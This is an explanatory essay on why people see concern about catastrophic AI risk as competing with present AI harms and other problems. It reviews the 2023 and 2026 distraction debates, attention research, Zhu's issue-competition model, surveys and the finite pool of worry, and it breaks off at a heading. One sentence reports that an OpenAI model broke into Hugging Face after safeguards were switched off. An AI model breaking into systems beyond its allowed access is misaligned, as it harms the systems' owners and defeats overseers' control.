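# Why People See Concerns About AI and Other Problems as Rivals

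## The belief that concern for one problem is taken from another

The competition intuition is the belief that giving attention or concern to one problem takes it from another. It is common in everyday arguments. Someone who raises money for stray dogs may be told that people are sleeping on the streets, and voters may ask why a government is funding a space mission rather than hospitals. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the belief usually appears as the distraction claim, the claim that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws attention or resources away from present AI harms. Catastrophic AI risk, which many writers call "existential risk", is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. Present AI harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and job loss.

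The intuition that concern for one problem is taken from another may be right for some pairs of problems and wrong for others. This is a factual question, separate from the psychological question of why so many people find the intuition natural.

### The complaint and its mirror image

The distraction claim spread in 2023, after a run of public warnings. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, eventually signed by over 30,000 people, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024) that researchers who worked on the social harms of AI objected to the letter. These researchers said it gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer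 of neural networks, left Google to speak about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to "instead focus our attention on problems of today". At the end of May, hundreds of executives and scientists signed a short statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in June that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. In an interview with the news site Context, she pointed to researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who had documented racial bias in facial recognition more than five years earlier. The journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial that month. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks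 today*, the extract reprinted by the AI Now Institute, describes researchers' frustration with "the doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". Buolamwini said in October that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The claim came from critics of the large AI companies and also from an executive at one of them, Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who warned in November that "sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" could crowd out nearer challenges.

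People who fear an AI catastrophe have made the reverse complaint, that concern for AI's present problems takes away from preventing catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, says that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed the effort to prevent that outcome. Bristow and colleagues report a related worry, among researchers who study how to control future AI, that dealing only with algorithmic harms might amount to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

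Concern about AI is also seen as competing with concern about problems outside AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May statement, contrasted the threat of extinction from AI with a pandemic still under way, a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change that had very likely begun. In July 2023 Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in the magazine *Noema* that making AI extinction a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Unusually, they explained how this could happen. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole public can end up focused on the same problem.

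A new round of this argument began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, in a post that drew about 37 million views. Within a week, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that urgent legislation was needed for dangers such as fraud, deepfakes and breach of copyright instead. Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but, drawing on Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, suggested that claims about existential threats may create a "convenient smokescreen" for the real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. The same month, Jacobin published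 Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), and the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026) released a video, *The AI risks being ignored*, on why the AI risks in the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about.

*The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (The Star, 2026) presents climate change and AI as frightening human-made problems, one of which "has raced to the forefront of the global conversation". In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, Margi Prideaux (2026) describes a community gathering shortly after floods in Nepal. A few people there were anxious about friends who did not answer the phone, while others huddled around a screen showing the 10% estimate, talking with what Prideaux calls "excited alarm". The scene vividly illustrates the belief that concern for one problem is taken from another, but it is weak evidence for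 that belief. Prideaux says the floods had dropped out of the headlines before most people registered them, so it is hard to know whether anyone around the screen would otherwise have been talking about Nepal.

A month earlier, Jack Hopkins (2026) had ranked the two problems in the opposite order in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*. He called AI the bigger priority, arguing that decisions about it in the next few years could shape how people handle every other challenge, including climate change. He also complained that AI was not getting the public urgency it needs. But he opened the essay by correcting an earlier, blunter version of the comparison, writing that "both deserve serious attention."

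As that correction suggests, people in these quarrels tend to blur two different claims. Ranking one problem above another is a claim about importance, while saying that one problem loses something because of the other is a claim about cause and effect. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Hopkins ranks the problems but does not allege any loss, whereas Buolamwini does allege one.

Other complaints are also described as being about distraction, but they could be true even if public attention were unlimited. The *Nature* editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, which suits technology firms, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer, because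 investors take each warning as a sign that the product is powerful. Ball objects to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in summer 2026, because that language shifts responsibility away from the company, which had switched off the usual safeguards.

### Four things that a problem might lose

Displacement happens when attention, worry, action or resources for one problem actually fall because they rise for another. These four are easy to confuse.

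Attention is what people notice, think about and discuss, and what editors choose to cover. Worry is the unease people feel about a threat. Action is what they do about it, including how they vote, what they give and which habits they change. Institutional resources are the money, staff and legislative time that governments, companies, foundations and universities assign to a problem. A drop in one does not necessarily cause a drop in the next.

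- **Attention without worry.** A woman whose father is in hospital spends the afternoon absorbed in a deadline. She thinks about him less than she did in the morning. She is no less worried, as she finds out when the phone rings.
- **Worry without action.** After a burglary on the street, a man frets about locks and hardly ever about fire. He still tests the smoke alarm on the first of the month, because he always has.
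- **Action without resources.** Volunteers who used to clear litter from a river move to a food bank. The council's budget for the river was fixed in the spring and stays where it was.
- **Resources without attention.** A health ministry reassigns half its restaurant inspectors to a new disease. Diners, who never thought much about inspectors, go on thinking about food poisoning exactly as often as before.

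The complaints from 2023 concern different items in this list. Whittaker spoke mainly of attention. Buolamwini named resources and the attention of legislators. Bristow and colleagues describe critics who add students and influential posts, which these critics say the other camp has been better at winning. No single kind of evidence can therefore settle the distraction claim. A survey might find that people who read about extinction worry about biased algorithms as much as before, but it would not show whether a parliamentary committee had spent five of its six hearings on extinction.

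Even in hearings and budgets, where the case for competition looks strongest because the total is fixed for a while, a gain for one problem need not mean a loss for any particular other. Suppose a half-hour news programme gives five minutes to AI catastrophe, five to present AI harms and twenty to everything else. If catastrophe gets ten minutes the next evening, the rest of the programme loses five. Present AI harms may shrink to two minutes, but they may also keep their five, or grow to eight while everything else drops to twelve, because the editor has decided that viewers want to hear about AI. Which item loses time depends on how the editor thinks, and an editor who files both stories under "AI" will choose differently from one who files them under "disasters" and "civil rights".

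### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes when more of one leads people to want less of the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements when it leads them to want more, as with printers and ink. Concerns can likewise be substitutes, where a rise in one lowers the other, or complements, where a rise in one raises the other. They can also be unrelated, where a change in one has little effect on the other. The competition intuition amounts to assuming that concerns are substitutes.

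Several writers have argued that concerns about catastrophic AI risk and present AI harms complement each other. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article by the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan, argues that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in *Current Affairs*, cites both extinction and a range of lesser catastrophes as reasons to ask why private companies should have such power over the future. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport says that AI companies have no idea how to build a machine that could end humanity, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Yet he blames the mayhem on the companies' pursuit of such a machine and wants outsiders to intervene. Someone who fears extinction could agree with much of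 this. The climate journalist Andy Revkin also addressed people whose main concern lies outside AI, telling readers to study the September warnings "whether your concern is climate change or political change or whatever".

These arguments are about what would be reasonable, and people do not always feel or act reasonably. If one law would reduce both kinds of harm, its supporters have a reason to work together. But only observation can show whether a reader who has just learned about the risk of extinction then cares more about biased hiring software.

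Concerns can also reinforce each other in public opinion while competing for a regulator's resources. A widely reported accident might raise public worry about every kind of AI danger, while a regulator with ten inspectors might be able to follow up only one kind. In *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price (2024) accepts both points. He asks why people should not care about short-term and long-term AI risks together, given that sound regulation has to deal with both. He concedes that limited time and money force choices, and argues that this is a reason to plan jointly, so that separate specialists do not waste effort. Joint planning is a sensible way to reduce waste, but it does not settle which danger the regulator should inspect.

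The effect may also be stronger in one direction than the other. Warnings about extinction might not change people's concern about bias, while a focus on bias makes extinction seem remote, or the reverse could be true. Whittaker's complaint and Yudkowsky's therefore need separate tests, because evidence against one does not refute the other.

Bristow and colleagues note that researchers on the two sides disagree even about how far resources are zero-sum, meaning that a gain for one side must be a loss for the other. They trace this partly to an older disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. That seems right, and it helps explain why the argument is so heated. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will consider every hour spent on it wasted, almost regardless of which worthier cause would have received that hour.

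### Whether it happens and why people believe it

To find out whether concern for one problem displaces concern for another, researchers have to compare the attention a problem received with what it would have received if the other had not been prominent. Simple trends can mislead because one event can raise interest in both problems. The release of a striking new AI model, for example, may raise interest in extinction and in copyright on the same day, which would hide any attention that one took from the other. In 2023, before experiments had tested whether one concern distracts from another, people asserted and denied it with great confidence and very few measurements.

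Some of the processes psychologists have proposed would cause real displacement if they work as described. The simplest is limited attention, since a person can follow only so many things in a day and a front page has only so much room. Another is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people have a limited total capacity for worry, so that more worry about one threat means less about others. A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts that worry about one threat raises worry about others. Moral licensing, in which people behave less well after a good deed because the deed seems to permit it, would displace action. For example, someone who has signed a petition about extinction might feel excused from signing the next one, about facial recognition.

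People may believe that concern for one problem takes away from concern for another even when it hasn't, and several processes could produce this belief. One is zero-sum thinking, the belief that one party's gain must be another's loss, whether or not it is. A person who thinks this way about money or status may think the same way about causes. Framing can also create the belief. A headline such as "Should we fear AI or climate change?" presents a choice that readers may not have to make. People who have spent years on one problem may also have a motive to call a newer one a distraction, and this may seem to them like a plain observation.

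Real and imagined competition can coexist, and a person can believe in real competition for poor reasons. Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that it is false. Clegg's employer had a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, receives grants for work on present harms. Neither fact is evidence about whether warnings of extinction divert money or legislators' time from that work.

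## Limited attention in individuals, news and politics

The best reason to think that one concern detracts from another is that attention is limited. Researchers have studied these limits for decades in individuals, the news and politics. At each level, a different resource is scarce and different people decide what to leave out.

### What a person can attend to

In *Attention and Effort* (1973), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a limited capacity for mental work, which people can divide quite freely among the things they are doing. A driver chatting to a passenger will usually stop talking to turn into traffic, because the turn takes more effort and leaves less attention for the conversation.

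Earlier theories had looked for a bottleneck, a stage at which the brain can handle only one message or one response at a time. Kahneman thought that the brain has both bottlenecks and a limited shared capacity, which predict different conflicts. Two tasks interfere at a bottleneck when they need the same mechanism, just as nobody can speak two sentences at once. If tasks draw on a shared capacity, even unrelated ones can interfere when they are demanding enough.

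The capacity Kahneman described grows as a person becomes more alert, at least up to a point, so it supports the competition intuition less than it seems to. In his example, a drowsy schoolboy attends to the wrong thing and also "has less attention to pay". Harder tasks draw more effort, much as a power station burns more fuel when somebody switches on a toaster, but the supply falls further behind demand as the load grows. Easy tasks may hardly interfere with each other.

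Kahneman argued that what he called an allocation policy, rather than the limit on attention itself, determines which task suffers. The policy depends on lasting dispositions (people notice their own name across a room), what the person is trying to do at that moment, how alert the person is and how much the tasks demand. When two tasks together need more attention than is available, people tend to complete one of them.

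Kahneman's evidence concerns very short periods. He and his colleagues used the width of people's pupils to measure effort during mental tasks, and found that it rose and fell from second to second. Someone absorbed in an article about extinction cannot take in an article about facial recognition at the same moment, but can read it five minutes later. Over a month, people's available time and interests probably matter more than mental effort, and Kahneman's theory barely addresses them.

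Economists have since adopted a similar idea. *The Economics of Attention* defines attention as the allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some tasks "to the exclusion of others". A resource is rivalrous if using it for one thing prevents its use for another, as with a seat on a train. At any given moment, this is close to true of attention by definition. But it doesn't follow that the extinction article displaced reading about another problem, since the reader might otherwise have read the football results.

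### Front pages, newscasts and hearings

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk used the idea of scarce attention to explain why some troubles become recognised public problems and then fade. In their account, people promote problems in public arenas, such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, charitable foundations and the cinema. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper has limited column space, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much money to give away. Saying that problems "compete" is shorthand for people competing to promote them in these arenas, where editors, politicians and donors choose among them.

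Hilgartner and Bosk also described five principles that help a problem get chosen, which Maratea lists in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008). It helps if promoters can present the problem dramatically, if they keep finding something new to say without wearying the audience, and if powerful political or economic interests take it up. The problem also has to suit the routines of the particular arena and touch on wider cultural preoccupations. In these terms, Whittaker's complaint about a "ghost story" was that extinction is more dramatic than competing problems. Its advantage on novelty is less obvious, because the predicted outcome is always the same.

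The arenas influence one another. When newspapers take up a problem, legislators may hold a hearing on it, which gives the newspapers more to report. A problem that gains attention in one arena can therefore come to dominate several, making attention more unequal than limited space alone would. But a prominent problem can also help related ones, because campaigners attach their own causes to whatever dramatic event is in the news.

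Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that people attend first to problems that affect them directly and may then have "very little surplus compassion left over" for problems that matter less to them personally. On this view, a recession would leave people with less concern for troubles abroad. But compassion is closer to worry than to attention, and people may still care about distant problems that they no longer have time to read about.

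In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu (1992) gives figures for how much news the media of the time could carry and how many issues the public could follow. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes, excluding commercials, and had room for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of *The New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. When researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Zhu thought this last limit was the most fundamental, because new channels and newsletters could add space for news but could not make audiences follow more issues.

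The internet was a harder test of that view. Maratea studied blogs in the 2000s and concluded that they had almost unlimited room for new claims but could not give readers more time. A few blogs received over 100,000 visits a day, but almost 90% received fewer than 100, so most bloggers who warned about a neglected problem would have reached few people.

Problems do displace one another in news and politics. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined what else was in the news when each of 5,212 natural disasters struck between 1968 and 2002. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and the storm not at all, and the US government sent no relief. About a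 year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

Two storms could differ for many reasons, and worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for events that fill the news but are unrelated to how badly disaster victims need help. The Olympics suit this purpose because the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about them during the Games. Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how many minutes each newscast gave to its top three stories. On the night in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three filled 16 and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else.

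Disasters that struck at such times were less likely to receive American relief, even after the researchers allowed for the numbers of people killed and affected. According to their estimates, quoted in the blog post *not surprising and yet* (2007), a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, and a disaster at the busiest times for news needed six times as many as one at the quietest.

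This is about as strong as evidence of displacement gets, but it is odd support for the intuition that concerns compete with each other. When the Olympics took airtime from floods and earthquakes, officials did not declare some of the disasters, so the victims lost relief that no rival cause gained. The events that drew attention away were also a sports tournament and a murder trial, which nobody would have thought of as rivals to concern about storms in India.

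Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of news coverage. Limited airtime cannot explain why editors preferred some disasters to others, because the newscast was the same length whichever they covered.

### Zhu's model of issues taking one another's audience

Zhu wanted to measure this competition between issues for the public's attention. Earlier researchers had often tracked one issue over time, comparing the number of news stories about it with the number of people who called it important. Zhu objected that this treated each issue as if it were alone in the news. In a preliminary test on three issues, he found that such studies overestimated the effect of an issue's own coverage by 30% to 78%.

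His alternative works like a tally of people moving house. An issue's audience is the percentage of the public who name it as the most important problem facing the country. In each period the issue gains some people from its rivals and loses some to them. With one rival, the model is:

change in P = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

P is the issue's audience and M is the number of news stories about the issue. Q and N are the same quantities for the rival. All four values come from the previous period. The researcher estimates the conversion rates, b and c, from the data.

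Zhu called the first part recruitment. It multiplies the issue's coverage by the rival's audience, because stories about the deficit can convert only people who are not already most concerned about the deficit. The second part, defection, multiplies the rival's coverage by the issue's audience, because the rival's coverage draws people out of that audience. With several rivals, the model adds the recruitment from each and subtracts the defection to each.

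As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of people name the deficit and 20% name a war, that there are ten stories about the deficit and five about the war, and that both rates are 0.01. The deficit recruits 0.01 × 10 × 20, or 2 percentage points, and loses 0.01 × 5 × 30, or 1.5 points, for a net gain of half a point from the war. Now suppose that 60% name the deficit and 10% name the war, with the same coverage. The deficit recruits 1 point and loses 3, so it shrinks despite having twice as many stories, because a dominant issue has few people left to recruit and many to lose.

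Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession, over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. He measured coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the evening news of three networks. He measured the issues' audiences with 16 national polls and estimated the weeks between polls by linear interpolation. If the three issues simply competed, news about each should have drawn people from the audiences of the other two, making all six recruitment rates positive.

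| News about | Audience of | Recruitment rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | 0.53 | Yes |
| War | Deficit | 0.47 | Yes |
| Recession | War | about 0.22 | No |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.045 | No |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.103 | Yes |
| War | Recession | −0.110 | Yes |

Each issue, the deficit and the war, did draw people from the other, at similar rates but at different times. The deficit gained people around the government shutdown of October 1990, while the war gained them after Iraq invaded Kuwait that August and again as American-led forces built up in the Gulf before the fighting.

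The recession was an exception. News about the deficit or the war increased the number of people who named the recession. Zhu's explanation is that reporters covering the deficit and the war often speculated about their effects on the economy. He called this one-way attraction, because news about the recession did not increase the number of people who named the other two issues.

Zhu concluded that competition was still the norm, because four of the six rates were positive. That is generous, since two of those four were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Of the four clear results, two show competition and two show the reverse. Zhu acknowledged that the three issues made up only about 40% of the poll answers, and that the model assumed people moved only among those three. He also acknowledged that he had no data on individuals, so he could not see whether the people who stopped naming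 the deficit were the ones who started naming the war. Filling in the gaps between polls is a further problem, because 16 polls stretched over 48 weeks contain much less information than 48 separate polls.

Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used far more data, compiling Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 in which Americans named the country's most important problem. Their analysis allowed for issues to compete, rise together or have no effect on each other. They found that the public's agenda was "essentially competitive" and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed in over sixty years. Issues involving materialist values (broadly, prosperity and physical safety) were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise together.

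*Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), an account from Zhu's research centre, CCR, places this result in a longer line of work. That work includes a 2013 study that found competition on social media and a 2014 study that found a mixture of competition and cooperation there, so the finding does not rest on Gallup's question alone. But the stability over sixty years has two possible explanations. People's time may be the real limit, since the internet multiplied the sources of news without adding hours to the day. The pattern may also come partly from asking people, decade after decade, for the *most* important problem.

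Studies of closely related issues, which matter most for the distraction claim, have had mixed results. Zhu cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it. But Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, followed four months of online news, blogs and Twitter posts after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014. They found that as attention to the ferry's owner rose, attention to the government's responsibility fell, in outlets of every political leaning.

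One difference may be that the owner and the government were rival answers to the question of who was to blame, whereas people can accept that cancer and AIDS both exist. Extinction and biased hiring software can likewise both be real problems, but people who argue over what the "real" danger of AI is treat them as rival answers.

### Share and amount

Arguments about lost attention often rely on percentages, but a topic's share of coverage can fall even when the amount of coverage stays the same. Suppose a newspaper prints two stories about AI each week, both about present harms. After a famous scientist warns of catastrophe, the paper starts printing four a week, two about present harms and two about catastrophe. Present harms have fallen from 100% of the paper's AI coverage to 50%, but readers can still learn as much about them as before.

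The same 50% could also describe quite different newspapers.

| | Stories on present harms | Stories on catastrophe | Present harms as share of AI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Paper adds two stories | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Paper replaces one story | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Paper expands everything | 4 | 4 | 50% |

A critic who complains that half of all AI news is now about doomsday would be right about all three papers, but only the one that replaces a story has cut its coverage of present harms.

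The newspaper that adds two stories about catastrophe may still have displaced something. If it always prints forty stories a week, it had to drop two others, perhaps a report on a bus strike and a restaurant review. Its attention is limited, and the concern about catastrophe has taken some of it, but that attention would otherwise have gone to buses and restaurants.

Even if the number of stories about present harms stays constant, present harms may still have lost coverage they would otherwise have received. The editor might have planned a third weekly story about them, because interest in AI was growing anyway, and then given the slot to the scientist instead. Neither the share nor the number of stories would reveal that loss.

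An issue's share of coverage can matter too. If most of what people read about "AI risk" concerns extinction, they may come to think the phrase means extinction, and a legislator who promises to deal with AI risk may feel no pressure to deal with anything else. This could affect present harms even if the number of stories about them stayed the same. But this effect is different from a loss of coverage and needs its own evidence.

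### Questions that limit the answers

Surveys can produce the same illusion. Suppose a hundred people all rate the seriousness of biased hiring software 8 out of 10 and rate every other AI problem lower. If a pollster asks them for the most serious AI problem, they will all name biased hiring software. Then thirty of them see a documentary about human extinction from AI and rate that danger 9, while still rating biased software 8. When the pollster asks again, the share naming biased software falls from 100% to 70%, even though nobody has become less concerned about it.

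When a poll question permits only one answer, every gain for one problem is a loss for another, regardless of how concerned people are about each. Allowing two or three answers loosens this constraint but does not remove it. The constraint affects the polls that Zhu used and the Gallup series behind Peng and Zhu's findings. Such questions are useful for learning what people put first, which often matters in elections, but they are a poor way to learn whether concern about a problem has fallen.

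People can think a problem is serious without making it a priority. In June 2026, the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered American voters and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely and left AI out of their top two.

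The numbers don't fully support the headline. A voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, counts as not caring, as does one who never thinks about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and a colleague offered a more careful explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. This resembles Hilgartner and Bosk's view that personal problems come first.

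If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without ranking AI highly, then about 2% expect extinction and rank AI highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else (4 points out of 73). Rounding makes these ratios imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people only slightly more likely to list it as a top issue. As of June 2026, this belief had not pushed many other problems off voters' lists.

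The poll treats AI as one issue, so it cannot show whether fear of extinction competes with concern about job loss. Both would raise the same number. A survey that splits AI into separate risks and limits how many each person can choose has the opposite bias, because a risk can gain votes only by taking them from others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. The experts chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

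The same study also included a question with no such limit. Experts rated the likely severity of harm from each risk over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5, and could give high ratings to as many risks as they liked. The five highest averages all fell between 3.44 and 3.49. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is much less severe than human extinction. These results suggest that experts can readily consider many AI risks grave at the same time.

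The two questions even produced different rankings of the risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth for severity. The question format doesn't fully explain this difference, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, whereas all of them chose three top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may have stood out more, or that the severity scale did not capture something the experts cared about.

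### From finite attention to a particular loss

*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the most explicit argument from limited attention that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. It points out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics cannot study every risk at once, and funders have to set priorities. It concludes that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from problems such as job loss, privacy and biased decisions. It also expects losses for climate change and other problems outside AI.

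Richards and colleagues are right about their starting point, and if total attention is fixed, a gain for one topic does leave less for all the others combined. But a conclusion about biased decisions in particular also requires a premise about which topic loses attention, and they do not provide one.

Even when total attention is finite, the effect of one topic's growth on another depends on where the extra attention comes from. Suppose that catastrophic AI risk goes from 1% of public attention to 6%, and that present AI harms start at 2%. If every other topic shrinks in proportion to its size, present harms fall to about 1.9%, which hardly anyone would notice. If people treat AI as a single subject and swap one part of it for another, present harms could lose their entire 2%, but the remaining three points would still have to come from other topics. If the warnings make people curious about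 AI in general, present harms could rise to 3%, with the extra attention for both AI topics coming from sport and celebrities.

The argument is also weaker because it lists so many causes that might lose attention. The more causes a new concern might draw attention from, the less it is likely to take from any one of them. If it gains five points of attention, for example, those points could come from privacy, from climate change, or partly from each, but privacy and climate change cannot both lose five.

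Their point that people copy one another's focus leaves open how broad that focus is. People who copy one another's interest in AI may end up reading about all of it. Richards and colleagues partly accept this when they grant that talk of rogue superintelligence draws politicians' and the public's attention to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire.

They also write that prioritising extinction may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but that "The converse is not true." Limited attention cannot explain this difference, because an hour that a legislator spends on facial recognition is an hour not spent on extinction, as Yudkowsky would complain. Their reason is that work on present problems, such as manipulation by AI or autonomous weapons, would also help to prevent a catastrophe, while rules written for hypothetical future systems would do little about present harms and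 might obstruct other rules. They suggest, for example, that limits on releasing AI models openly could hamper efforts to make the industry more transparent. These arguments are about which policies work, and they would be just as good or bad if legislators had unlimited time.

The argument from finite attention is much stronger where a fixed amount has already been set aside for AI. If a committee has six hearings on AI, a newspaper has one AI reporter or a foundation has an annual AI budget, any time or money spent on catastrophic risks has to come from other AI topics. In these cases the argument's missing premise is nearly true by design. But the amount may not stay fixed for long, because a legislature alarmed about AI can schedule more hearings and a newspaper can hire a second reporter. Finding out whether warnings about AI catastrophe have mostly divided existing attention or mostly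 enlarged it requires records of coverage, searches and funding, because reasoning about the limits of the human mind can't settle it.

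## Whether worry is limited in total

People's attention is limited, but that does not show that their worry is. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Writers on climate change repeated this idea for about fifteen years, based largely on a study of 14 farmers. Since 2020, a pandemic and a war have allowed much better tests, and most of the results are evidence against the hypothesis.

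### From manuscript rejections to Argentine farms

Later writers usually trace the idea to a 1991 article by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. According to the summary in *Patricia W. Linville*, Duke University's list of her publications, they asked whether people prefer emotionally powerful events to happen close together or apart. For example, would an academic rather receive two manuscript rejections on the same day or on different days? The article was not about threats to society.

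Their explanation is called the renewable resources model. Roelofsma and Versteeg (2012) describe it in *Preference for Combining or Separating Events in Human and Avatar Decisions* as the idea that people have a limited emotional capacity and so generally prefer to spread events out. When Roelofsma and Versteeg repeated the original choice problems, they got the original result, except among people who decided through an avatar, a digital stand-in, who were more willing to have events come together.

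If people's capacity to cope with bad news is "renewable" and recovers overnight, waiting a day before the next piece helps. Such a capacity limits how much someone can cope with at once, but it gives no reason to expect that a person who worries about money all year will worry less about the climate over that year.

In *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) turned the idea into a claim about competing risks. In September 2002, they gave members of a farmers' association in the Argentine Pampas maps and descriptions of two pieces of land, with six lots on each, and asked each farmer to decide what to plant in every lot. In the first round, the only climate information the farmers had was from past years. They then saw a forecast of La Niña conditions, which meant a very dry spring, and made all the decisions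 again. In each round, they rated their worry about four risks from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried").

| Worry about | Without the forecast | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| The political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast made the farmers more worried about the climate, but their worry about politics fell by half a point, although the political situation in the exercise had not changed. Hansen and colleagues took this as some evidence of a finite pool of worry. They also found that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 in the first round and −0.47 in the second.

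These results are weak. The fall in political worry was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Neither correlation was significant either, because with only 14 people a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.53. The largest change in the table is a rise of 1.8 points in worry about input prices, the opposite of what a finite pool predicts. The farmers' total worry, measured by adding up the four ratings, was also higher with the forecast (31.3) than without it (28.9).

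The hypothesis could still be true if the farmers had worries nobody asked about and one of those shrank to make room. But a defender could give that explanation for any result, so accepting it would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove.

The study also had no comparison group. The same 14 farmers did both rounds, in the same order, although *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) describes them as seeing either the dry forecast or information about past seasons. Someone who rates politics a 9 may well rate it an 8 the second time, after spending a long time thinking about maize. A second group that repeated the exercise without a forecast would have shown how much the ratings change anyway.

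### How the idea spread

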